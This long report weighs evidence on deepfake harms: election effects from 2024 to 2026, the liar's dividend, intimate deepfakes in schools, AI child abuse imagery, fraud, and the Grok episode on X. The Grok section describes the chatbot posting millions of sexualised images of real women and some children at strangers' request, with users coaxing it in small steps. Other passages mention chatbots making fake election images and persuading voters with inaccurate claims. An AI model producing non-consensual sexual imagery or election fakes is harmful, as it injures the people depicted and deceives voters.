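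| Anti-Fake News Act, Malaysia, 2018 | No: the main "fake news", on 1MDB, was largely true | Largely a pretext, to judge by a deputy minister's remark | Yes: anything "partly false" | Yes: a jailed critic of the police, an investigation of the opposition leader |
| Online falsehoods law, Singapore, 2019 | Partly: falsehoods were real, but many examples came from abroad | Yes | Yes: a minister decides what is false | Yes: the first four orders went to government critics |

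## Have deepfakes damaged elections and trust in evidence as predicted?

Nobody has shown that a deepfake changed the result of a national election, though people have been predicting it since 2018. The other main prediction, that deepfakes would make people doubt genuine recordings, is harder to check, but some politicians have tried to benefit from that doubt.

### The predictions

The earliest forecasts were more about knowledge than votes. In 2018 Franklin Foer wrote in The Atlantic that manipulated video would destroy faith in "our strongest remaining tether to the idea of common reality". Habgood-Coote quotes him alongside writers who expected an "infopocalypse".

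Forecasts about elections are easier to test because they came with dates. *Deepfakes and Democracy* (Cavedon-Taylor, 2025) quotes two academics who found it "chilling" to think what deepfakes might do to the 2020 American presidential election. Deepfakes had no visible effect on it. The damage came from politicians who claimed the vote was rigged, which required no new technology. New AI models prompted similar warnings. In 2019 OpenAI held back the strongest versions of its text generator GPT-2, partly for fear of misinformation, and in 2023 reporters expected a flood of falsehoods when Meta released its LLaMA model.

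The warnings peaked before 2024, when nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites one writer who predicted a "tech-enabled Armageddon". In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk. In a large survey of AI researchers that Simon and Altay cite, 86% were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information.

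### Reviews of the 2024 elections

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2024), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 cases. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that each of the other 39 would have cost at most a few hundred dollars to make without AI, by hiring a voice actor or a Photoshop expert.

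"Cheap fakes" are ordinary edits, such as slowing down a speech or cutting the word "not" out of a sentence. The News Literacy Project, an American non-profit, found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI content in misinformation about the 2024 US election. In Bangladesh they were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes.

Kapoor and Narayanan relied on cases that WIRED's staff had noticed, and they acknowledge that the total may be low because some were missed. But the German Marshall Fund's list, which began in September 2023, had only 133 entries. Kapoor and Narayanan also judged intent themselves, and they had to correct an early version that said most of the AI use was not deceptive, when only half was. Their argument about cost has aged less well than the rest. A political party can easily afford a few hundred dollars, but that price would stop a teenager or anyone who wanted a thousand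 versions.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, monitored public sources during campaigns and counted AI fakes that went viral. By May 2024, according to TechInformed, it had seen signs of AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023. The IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) reports 16 confirmed viral cases in the British general election that July, and Europarabct reports 11 for the French and European Parliament elections combined. The institute found far more in the American campaign but described the volume as "still relatively moderate", according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024).

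In January 2025 the Alan Turing Institute told a British parliamentary committee that it had no conclusive evidence that AI fakes had meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, Stockwell explained that AI fakes were rare compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and that the people who saw them often already agreed with the message. He also described harms beyond election results. Some voters were unsure whether the material they saw was authentic. Others accused a real candidate of being an AI invention because his profile picture looked edited, and he received abuse. Several women politicians were depicted in deepfake pornography, which Stockwell feared would discourage other women from standing.

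Simon and Altay argue that so little happened mainly because mass persuasion hardly ever works, with or without AI. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in American general elections, which found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on how people voted. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, and the effect on turnout was tiny. People also tend to look for falsehoods that suit them, so additional falsehoods mostly compete for the same readers. Simon and Altay had doubted the predictions before 2024, and they limit their argument to democracies.

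Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, similarly says in *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy* (2024) that deepfakes do not seem to have been decisive in any election he knows of. These reviewers established that the predicted flood of deepfakes did not arrive in 2024, but none of them measured the effect of particular fakes on votes. They say less about how the few fakes in circulation affected the people who saw them.

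### The Slovak recording and the Biden robocall

People who think a deepfake has already swung an election usually point to Slovakia's parliamentary vote of 30 September 2023. Two days before it, a recording spread on Facebook and Telegram in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with the journalist Monika Tódová. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI. The timing made the recording hard to rebut, because Slovak law requires a media silence before the vote. Meta's policy on manipulated media at the time covered video but not audio. Šimečka's party lost to Robert Fico's Smer by about 18% to 23%.

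In 2024 Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik examined the case in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review and found no good evidence that the recording decided the election. Fico's party had led most polls for months, few Slovaks trusted their institutions, and prominent politicians were already spreading falsehoods. Research on political advertising also suggests that one clip would normally shift far less than the five-point margin in two days. The recording may have lost Šimečka some votes, but nobody can say how many.

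In the best-known American case, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a phone call on 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary. A voice that sounded like Joe Biden's told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a consultant who had worked for one of Biden's rivals, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. Kramer said he wanted to alert the country to the dangers of AI. If that is true, the call was meant as a warning about deepfakes, like the fake videos that newsrooms made in 2019.

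Biden's name was not on the ballot, but he won easily with write-in votes. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that rules against such calls had existed for years and that a human impersonator could have recorded the message. They also doubt that many people believed the president had personally phoned them.

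### What people saw in India and Taiwan

For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people who worked on these elections, 35 in Taiwan and 37 in India. In Taiwan they spoke to "defenders", such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials, in the weeks around the national election of 13 January 2024. In India they arrived just as the results came out, and also interviewed influencers, political consultants and others who make content for a living.

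Defenders in both places had expected AI to be used mainly for fakes that would deceive voters about candidates. They had taught the public to spot such fakes, set up units to analyse them and acquired detection software, but few appeared. Daepp and colleagues attribute part of this mismatch to the word "deepfake", which led everyone to picture the same threat and prioritise defences against it.

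Most AI portrayals of politicians were of other kinds. Indian supporters of Prime Minister Narendra Modi put his face on a dancing rapper. Candidates had their own speeches dubbed into other languages. Opponents of two opposition leaders pasted them into a Bollywood scene in which the characters lament their failures. One consultant said he deliberately made a candidate's image cartoonish because viewers who liked the message did not care whether the picture was real.

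Daepp and colleagues were more worried about operators using AI to reword one message hundreds of times, so that it seemed to come from many independent people. Nobody would call this a deepfake. An Indian influencer explained that fact-checkers notice when accounts post identical captions. In Taiwan, bursts of reworded posts followed a government alert that mistranslated "satellite" as "missile". Audrey Tang, the digital minister, compared the effect to a denial-of-service attack, in which attackers flood a website with traffic so that nobody else can reach it.

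In interviews, people can only report what they noticed and are willing to admit. The team spoke to no creators of propaganda in Taiwan, and the Indians who agreed to talk probably did not include the worst offenders. Still, the interviewees' account fits the counts from 2024. It also suggests that the alarm did harm unrelated to censorship, because sincere people spent time and money preparing for the wrong thing.

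### The elections of 2025 and 2026

Some fakes in 2025 were bolder. Two days before Ireland's presidential election in October, a fake news bulletin in the style of the national broadcaster RTÉ showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63% of the vote. In the Netherlands, two MPs from Geert Wilders's party turned out to be running a Facebook page that posted AI images of his rival Frans Timmermans, and Wilders apologised. Stockwell's review of the year, *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (2025), described attempts to reduce turnout and more sophisticated falsehoods that were harder to debunk. Stockwell thought some political parties had made matters worse.

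Campaigns used AI in far more advertising in the American midterms of 2026 than in the previous cycle, when they spent virtually nothing on such ads. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI by early September (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). By mid-October the count was 220 and the spending at least $137 million, according to Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). More than 70% of the videos carried no notice that AI had been involved, according to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). In *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026), Michael Franz and Travis Ridout, who work on the count, attribute the missing notices to a patchwork of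 state laws.

Republican campaigns and their allies made more than 80% of the AI-generated ads, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). AI let them show an opponent next to Hillary Clinton or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, whom many conservative voters dislike. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes invented scenes with defaced Bibles, expensive dinners and a board game with a "Death to America" card.

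The forecasts came partly true, two years late. Deepfakes of candidates are now a normal part of American campaigning, but campaigns and political committees make most of them, rather than the foreign spies that early warnings described. Cost or convenience must matter more than Kapoor and Narayanan thought, because organisations that could always afford actors and editors switched to AI within one election cycle.

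The Wesleyan figures are weak evidence about harm, though, because they measure spending rather than persuasion and cover synthetic media in general, including ads in which AI only touched up a picture. The total is also less than 1% of the $15 billion or more spent on the 2024 elections.

Foreign operations also continued. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and placed almost 100 of their fabricated stories with small and medium-sized news outlets. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) mentions this case and describes tests by the Brennan Center, the law and democracy think tank where Ahmed works. Between February and August, popular chatbots consistently argued against false claims about elections. But most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even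 when they had made the item themselves, and follow-up tests in October still found chatbots that would make fake election images.

### Do deepfakes persuade better than other falsehoods?

Much of the alarm assumes that fake video fools people better than false text does. In 2020 Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested this on 5,750 Americans. They placed invented scandals about a politician in a simulated news feed, showing them to some participants as a deepfake video and to others as audio or text. Nearly half of the people who saw the deepfake believed the scandal was real, about as many as believed the audio or text version.

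In a 2021 study of political video in general, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues at MIT found that people were more inclined to believe something had happened if they saw it than if they read a transcript, but video changed their opinions only slightly more than the transcript did. A small Dutch experiment from the same year had a more worrying result. Viewers of a deepfake in which a Christian Democrat politician joked about the crucifixion thought less of him afterwards, though no less of his party.

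These studies all used fakes that now look dated. Better video generators probably do not overturn the main comparison, because a text headline has no realism to improve. If a headline can fool as many people as a video, realism is not what matters most. Simon and Altay make a similar point about sources, arguing that a blurred phone video broadcast by the BBC will influence more people than a perfect one from a stranger.

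A deepfake may also do damage without fooling anyone. In 2026 the psychologists Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky published experiments in which people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. A specific warning that the video was fake reduced its influence, but some people who believed the warning still used the confession to judge the person. *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (Rini 2020) describes an early example of someone counting on this effect. In 2018 a Reddit user asked for a fake gay video of Ramzan Kadyrov, the ruler of Chechnya, and remarked that everyone would know it was fake but that it would ruin him anyway. The makers of the midterm ads may be relying on the same effect when they show a candidate beside Hillary Clinton.

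Newer models have become better at persuading people in conversation. In experiments published in Nature in December 2025, chatbots that argued for a candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland shifted voters' preferences by more than video ads usually do. They did it mainly by presenting factual claims and evidence, some of them inaccurate. This is a reason to worry about AI in elections but not about deepfakes, and a rule on faked recordings would not cover it.

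### The liar's dividend

Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, two American law professors, pointed out that once people know recordings can be faked, a guilty person can dismiss a real one, an advantage they called the liar's dividend. The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, published in the American Political Science Review in 2024. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician. Some then saw a statement, written by the researchers, in which the politician called the story false.

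When participants had only read about the scandal, the lie raised support for the politician more than silence or an apology did, among supporters and opponents alike. It mostly failed when they had watched the scandal on video. It also did not lower their trust in the media generally. So in these experiments people still treated video as good evidence, and they were right to do so. Better generators are most likely to change this result, since it depended on viewers thinking that a convincing video was hard to fake. The data were collected before most people could make one by typing a request.

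Some politicians have dismissed recordings as AI fakes despite evidence that they were real. In 2023 Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, the finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, said that leaked recordings of him accusing party colleagues of corruption were machine-generated. Experts consulted by the news site Rest of World judged at least one of them authentic, by which time he had lost the finance ministry. In September 2025 Donald Trump said that a video of a bag falling from a White House window was probably AI-generated, although his staff had confirmed it to reporters. He added that he might blame AI if something really bad happened.

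People also use doubt about what is real against opponents. In August 2024 Trump claimed that Kamala Harris had faked a photograph of the crowd at one of her rallies. The Atlantic Council (2024) pointed out that thousands of people had attended and journalists had taken their own pictures. It found it ironic that months of warnings about fakes had led to a real photograph being called fake.

The most serious case was in Gabon, where President Ali Bongo disappeared from public view after a stroke in 2018 until a video of him came out around the end of the year. Opponents said the video was a deepfake and Bongo was dead. Rini thinks it was probably genuine, since Bongo later reappeared, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup. Alarm about deepfakes may therefore have done more political damage in Gabon than any deepfake.

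Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 194,000 people in 40 countries that helps explain the liar's dividend. It found that people were good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. If that is right, repeatedly telling voters to distrust what they see will protect them only slightly against fakes and will make genuine evidence easier to dismiss.

### What makes a recording trustworthy

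Rini expected the liar's dividend to do deeper damage than any single lie, because it would remove the backstop that recordings provide. Recordings sometimes expose a particular lie, as the White House tapes exposed Richard Nixon's part in the Watergate cover-up, but she thinks the lies they deter matter more.

Rini's argument depends on a distinction between seeing something for yourself and taking someone's word for it. Philosophers have often held that looking at a photograph is closer to seeing. A painter can add an imaginary tree, so a viewer has to trust the painter, whereas a camera records whatever is in front of it. Rini fears that deepfakes will leave video with no more authority than a painting. She imagines a series of public disputes in which a politician denies a recording, experts disagree, and everyone believes the side they already supported, until nobody fears being caught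 on tape.

She also considers why Photoshop did not already do this to photographs. One of her answers is that video grips people more, so losing faith in it would be more disturbing. Another is that when someone doubts a video and asks for a second one from another angle, a faker can now easily produce that too with AI.

Habgood-Coote's reply, that viewers always relied on the practices of photographers and publishers, draws on the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. In Goldberg's example, when we read a thermometer, we rely on many people we will never meet to have designed, made and maintained it properly. Habgood-Coote thinks the same is true of video. People were already misusing video by cutting it or giving it a false caption, so in his view deepfakes make it somewhat less reliable but do not change what kind of evidence it is.

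Goldberg has another example, the thought "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now". Eve Chiu, who runs the Taiwan FactCheck Center, reasoned almost exactly like this when Daepp and colleagues asked how she knew that a video of an American politician backing a Taiwanese party was fake. She didn't need to analyse the footage because, she answered, if he had really said it, there would have been an international outcry in The New York Times and on CNN and the BBC.

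In *Pyrite or Panic?* (2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, information warfare specialist Gavin Wilde argues for improving institutional safeguards rather than digital ones. On this view, strengthening the courts, newsrooms and archives that vouch for recordings would do more good than building better deepfake detectors.

The evidence so far favours Habgood-Coote and Wilde. Journalists and witnesses settled the question of the Harris crowd without any special technology, and the Tamil Nadu minister lost his post despite his denial. But Chiu could rely on outside reporting because her case involved a famous person and a dramatic statement. The New York Times would probably not report what a local councillor said to a developer in a car park. A recording of that conversation might be the only evidence of it, and Rini's worry would then apply fully.

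### Reasons not to call the alarm overblown

Deepfakes may have done little harm in 2024 because people prepared for them. The New Republic reported that in February of that year OpenAI, Meta, Google, Microsoft and other companies signed an accord on election deepfakes with seven goals, including prevention and detection. In *AI-pocalypse Now?* (2024), a Munich Security Conference paper, Randolf Carr and Paula Köhler note that people quickly exposed both the Biden call and the Chinese-made fakes in Taiwan's election. Daepp and colleagues also think defenders helped limit hostile deepfakes. In *Countdown to the Midterms*, Linzer and Harper (2025) warn against taking that success as a sign of stability.

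The best evidence for this argument comes from India. Several creators told Daepp and colleagues that fear of prosecution or of losing their reputation had made them careful. One AI entrepreneur began to put a visible watermark on his work after a deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused a national outcry, and founders of other start-ups turned down requests they thought unethical. Taiwan had criminalized distributing deepfakes of candidates, which may have had a similar effect. So alarm and law probably prevented some fakes. But they also seem to have frightened people who had done nothing wrong, since the entrepreneur had at first stopped making deepfakes altogether.

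But preparation can't explain everything. There was much less preparation in 2020, and deepfakes did not disrupt that election either. Slovakia was badly prepared in 2023, and even so the evidence of an effect there is poor. Nothing stopped people from making cheap fakes in 2024, and these too seem to have changed few minds, which fits Simon and Altay's explanation better than it fits preparation.

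Another objection is that researchers can only count the fakes they find, and it is a strong one for some kinds of content. Indian and Taiwanese fact-checkers told Daepp and colleagues that video was hard to monitor, because most video platforms have no tool for tracing a clip to its source, and many fakes spread through private messages. The Iranian stories fooled editors at real outlets before OpenAI found them. But a fake that reached enough people to decide a national election would be hard to hide, since the losing side would have a strong motive to look for it. Undetected fakes are therefore more likely to be many small deceptions than one large one.

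Even small deceptions could matter in local elections. Stockwell told the British committee that voters may be more open-minded about local candidates because they know less about them, and that fewer fact-checkers watch local races. Nearly all the reviews of 2024 covered national votes, so they don't show whether he is right. Taiwan elected thousands of local officials on 28 November 2026, and Americans elected many state and local officials earlier that month. Those elections should provide better evidence, but researchers need months to work out whether fakes changed any votes.

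Cavedon-Taylor thinks people who expect deepfakes to do more damage as the tools improve have misunderstood why they failed. Cloned voices were already good enough to trick company employees into transferring money in 2019, so quality can't have been the main obstacle in politics. He thinks deepfakes have made little difference because politics is already so full of lies and spin that one more falsehood hardly matters. This doesn't reassure him, because a good fake would do more harm if voters and politicians began to care more about the truth. The existence of deepfakes would then be a reason against cleaning up politics.

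His explanation would also account for the midterms, in which campaigns spent $137 million on AI ads but no one could point to a race the ads decided. It is less useful against Rini, because she never claimed that deepfakes would win elections. She predicted a slow loss of confidence in recordings, and in 2020 she asked readers to think ahead "perhaps five years or ten". Experiments on the liar's dividend do not yet cover the video generators people now use, and the ten-year period she suggested ends in 2030.

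## How much harm do intimate deepfakes and deepfake fraud do?

Deepfakes have hurt many more people through sexual images and fraud than through elections. The evidence is better for sexual images because researchers have asked large samples of people whether they had been victims. Most fraud figures don't show whether the criminal used a deepfake.

### Surveys of victims and perpetrators

In mid-2023 the polling company YouGov surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries for Rebecca Umbach, Nicola Henry and colleagues. About 2.2% said they had been the target of a sexual deepfake, and 1.8% admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share one. The survey also covered real intimate pictures taken or shared without consent. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) reports that 22.6% had suffered at least one of these abuses, including threats. Deepfakes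 therefore affected roughly one in ten victims of image-based sexual abuse two years before the Grok affair.

In an earlier survey of 6,109 people in Britain, Australia and New Zealand by Asher Flynn and colleagues, a far higher share, 14.1%, said someone had made, distributed or threatened to distribute a digitally altered sexual image of them. The question covered any alteration, including crude Photoshop work, so the result doesn't show how many of the images were deepfakes. Umbach's question was narrower, but 2.2% is so low that a few careless answers could inflate it. Undercounting is also likely, since people can't report images they have never seen.

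Rates among teenagers seem to be higher. Thorn, an American child-protection charity that also sells detection software, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in late 2024. About 6% said someone had made a deepfake nude of them, and 13% knew someone it had happened to. Only 2% admitted making one, about two dozen people, which is too few to say much about who they are or why they did it. In February 2026 UNICEF extrapolated from surveys to estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries had been victims in the past year.

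### Schools

In September 2023 more than 20 girls in Almendralejo, a town in south-west Spain, learned that classmates had used an app to turn their social media photographs into nudes. The youngest girl was 11. A juvenile court later gave 15 of the children responsible a year's probation. At Lancaster Country Day School in Pennsylvania, police found 347 fake images and videos of 60 girls, and prosecutors charged two boys. Someone had reported the images through a state tip line in November 2023, but the school did not tell the police, and the boys went on making them.

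The problem was largest in South Korea. Students there shared lists of affected schools in August 2024 after journalists exposed Telegram groups that traded fake nudes of classmates, teachers and soldiers. Police arrested 682 people for deepfake sex crimes that year, about 80% of them teenagers.

A 2024 American survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, suggests that the known cases are a small part of the total. Of the high-school students it questioned, 15% knew of an intimate deepfake of someone connected with their school. Several students may have had the same image in mind, so this doesn't mean that 15% were victims. The group generally defends free expression online, so it had little reason to exaggerate.

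### Effects on victims

Most research on the effects covers the abuse of intimate images of all kinds, not only deepfakes. Clare McGlynn and colleagues interviewed 75 victims, who described their lives as divided into before and after the abuse, with isolation and a constant fear that the pictures would come back. In the ten-country survey, women and men reported abuse at similar rates, but women reported more harm. Nearly a third of all victims had told nobody.

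A sexual deepfake, like the fake confessions that Clark and Lewandowsky tested, can do damage even when nobody believes it. Schoolmates who share a fake nude often know that an app made it, but the girl it depicts is still humiliated.

Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist, found her face in a pornographic video in April 2018, after she criticised nationalist politicians over their response to the rape and murder of a child. She went to hospital with palpitations, and later wrote that she became much more cautious about what she posted. Cara Hunter, a politician in Northern Ireland, learned of a fake pornographic video of herself weeks before the 2022 Assembly election. She kept her seat by 14 votes, so even a small effect on voters could have changed the result, but nobody measured the video's effect.

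In December 2024 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, found sexual deepfakes of 26 members of the US Congress. Twenty-five were women, nearly one in six of the women then serving. After the researchers alerted the members' offices, almost all the material disappeared from the sites, a result few private citizens could expect.

No study has counted how many women leave public life because of deepfakes. The nearest evidence is a 2020 UNESCO survey of journalists, in which 73% of the women had experienced online violence and 30% said they had responded by censoring themselves on social media. The survey covered all kinds of online abuse and predates most deepfake tools. The claim that deepfakes drive women out of public life therefore rests on testimony like Ayyub's, which is credible but can't show how common that response is.

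Deepfakes lead some people to stop speaking publicly, and any judgment about whether regulating deepfakes amounts to censorship should take that into account.

### AI-made images of child abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child abuse images online and has them removed. In 2025 its analysts judged 8,029 AI-generated images and videos to be realistic child sexual abuse, according to the IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). They found 3,440 AI videos that year, up from 13 in 2024, and the IWF's *AI becoming 'child sexual abuse machine'* (2026) notes that these often showed recognisable real children. Much of this material therefore has real victims. In October 2026 the IWF said it had found more AI images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

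These figures count what a few dozen analysts found and assessed, so they partly reflect how hard the analysts looked. They may also miss more AI images as the tools improve, because an image that passes for a photograph isn't counted as AI-generated. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that the overly polished look by which analysts used to recognise AI images was no longer a reliable sign in 2025.

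Children's own reports are closer to a count of victims. Under-18s in Britain can ask Report Remove, a service run by the IWF and the helpline Childline, to take down sexual images of themselves. In 2025, 397 reports included images that the child said were fake, and in the first six months of 2026, 420 did, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Analysts confirmed that 268 of the 420 included images that met the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. The fakes include images made with ordinary photo editing as well as AI. The service only began asking children whether images were fake in 2025, so there are no earlier figures to compare the rise against.

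A much larger American figure is misleading as a measure of deepfakes. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 67,000 reports connected with AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg found that the great majority came from Amazon, which had detected abuse images in data it had collected to train its models. Amazon's reports are serious, but they concern existing photographs rather than new fakes.

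### Grok on X

Until late 2025, making and spreading an intimate deepfake usually took four steps: finding a tool, getting a photograph, generating the image in private and posting it elsewhere (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*). In December xAI let Grok edit images on X, which reduced them to one. A stranger could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly under her picture.

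Paul Bouchaud of the non-profit AI Forensics studied 50,000 tweets that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reported that more than half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) found that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women.

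The third and highest estimate came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit that X had sued, unsuccessfully, in 2023. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 9 January, and used AI to help class 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised. That is 65%, or about 3 million images across the whole period, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The centre also estimated that 23,000 images showed children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. This estimate is rougher than the 3 million figure because it would correspond to only about a hundred images in the sample.

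The 3 million figure is a count of images, not victims. The centre also counted images of people in swimwear and underwear, and it didn't look at what users had asked for, so the total includes invented people and users who wanted a picture of themselves. Even if only one image in ten showed a real person who had not agreed, that would be 300,000 images in less than a fortnight.

X first limited image requests to paying subscribers, then on 14 January restricted edits that undressed real people. Musk wrote that day that Grok should allow upper-body nudity only of "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)" when adult content was switched on. Journalists reported that the separate Grok app would still undress people.

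Fontana and colleagues measured how often Grok still made sexualised images of real people without their consent after these changes. They sampled 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March and examined about 50,000 in which it had made an image. Around 3% contained a non-consensual sexualised image. In those conversations, 81% of the targets looked female. Celebrities made up 24% and content creators 25%, but 23% were private individuals. Users often made their requests in small steps, asking for tighter clothes, then a different pose, then see-through fabric.

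The two studies counted different things, so the fall from 65% to 3% is not a reliable measure of how well the new restrictions worked. Fontana's team counted only conversations with evidence of a request to sexualise a real person, and had human annotators check the AI model that sorted the conversations. The model flagged 2,643 conversations, and only about 1,500 remained after the human check. The January estimates relied partly on similar automated sorting, so they may be too high. Fontana's figure may be too low, because the team could not retrieve 1,436 conversations, some of which X may have removed for being abusive. The abuse did continue for at least two months after xAI said it had acted.

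The weekend before Ofcom opened its case on 12 January, Indonesia and Malaysia said they would block Grok, according to The Record. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Probed by EU Over Grok's Spread of Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports. In the United States, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI demanding that it stop Grok from making such images and delete existing ones. The Washington State Attorney General's Office lists Kansas, Oklahoma and Utah as well as New York among the signatories, so it is hard to describe the outcry as one party's plot.

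Ofcom has still not ruled on X. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that on 14 October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had found that unverified accounts could sometimes see pornography that X should have kept behind an age check, but it dropped that part of the case without ruling on it once X fixed the fault. Ofcom could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or ask a court to block the site in Britain. Ofcom would probably have moved faster if it were looking for an excuse to shut X down.

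Victims and local governments have sued in several American courts. In March three Tennessee teenagers brought a class action over an app that they say used xAI's model to make sexual images of them (Huo, 2026, *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material*). The suit now also names Stability AI, another maker of image generators, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). Baltimore also sued in March. KQED reports that the plaintiffs in a California case include a man who had posted a shirtless photograph and a woman who says her father used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a child. In September a federal judge in California refused to pause a proposed class action over Grok deepfakes or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or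 Transferred*.

A complaint filed in November shows how an episode like this can push someone out of public conversation. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of the website MuslimGirl, alleges that Grok removed her hijab and put her in lingerie at strangers' request. She says that when she reported the images, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else, and that the police advised her to make her account private. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) stresses that nobody has yet proved these claims.

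Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November, accusing them of misleading consumers about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself unlawful (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). X's safety team replied that it bans such images and that users had deliberately got round its protections. xAI had already sued one of those users in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). Getting round the protections would explain some of the worst images, but users did not need to do so to request a bikini in early January.

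### Fraud

The Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, suffered the best-documented deepfake fraud. In January 2024 a finance employee there received a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. He suspected a trick until he joined a video call and saw what looked like the officer and several colleagues, all of them fake. He then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about $25 million. Police said the criminals had prepared the footage in advance from public recordings, so the figures on screen gave orders but could not hold a conversation. That July, someone cloned the voice of Ferrari's chief executive to call another executive, who foiled the attempt by asking which book his boss had recently recommended to him.

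The Arup case became famous partly because it was rare. Hong Kong's government told legislators in June 2024 that police had recorded three frauds involving deepfakes since the start of 2023. Police recorded nearly 40,000 frauds of all kinds in 2023 alone. The deepfake figure is one of the few official counts of deepfake fraud, though it leaves out victims who never realised a face was fake.

American figures are larger and less precise. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) gave a total for internet crime complaints involving AI for the first time. There were 22,364, with reported losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to internet crime. As PPC Land points out, the FBI counted a complaint only if the person filing it mentioned AI, so the total misses victims who didn't notice its use. The total also covers emails, fake profiles and romance scam scripts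 written by chatbots, none of which are deepfakes. The true cost of deepfakes could therefore be above or below $893 million.

Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI losses. Criminals advertise these scams with AI videos of trusted people and use chatbots to talk to thousands of targets at once, but the FBI doesn't separate the losses from the two methods. "Distress" calls, in which a cloned voice begs a grandparent for money, get a lot of press coverage but accounted for only about $5 million.

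Dollar losses are also a poor measure of the harm from some crimes. Extortion and harassment made up 11% of the AI complaints but only 0.5% of the losses. A teenager threatened with a fake nude may be harmed without losing any money for the FBI to count.

UK Finance, the trade body for Britain's banks, put fraud losses for 2024 at £1.17 billion. It sorts them by type of scam, such as a false investment or someone posing as the police, and not by whether the criminal used AI, so citing the total as the cost of deepfakes is a misuse of the figure.

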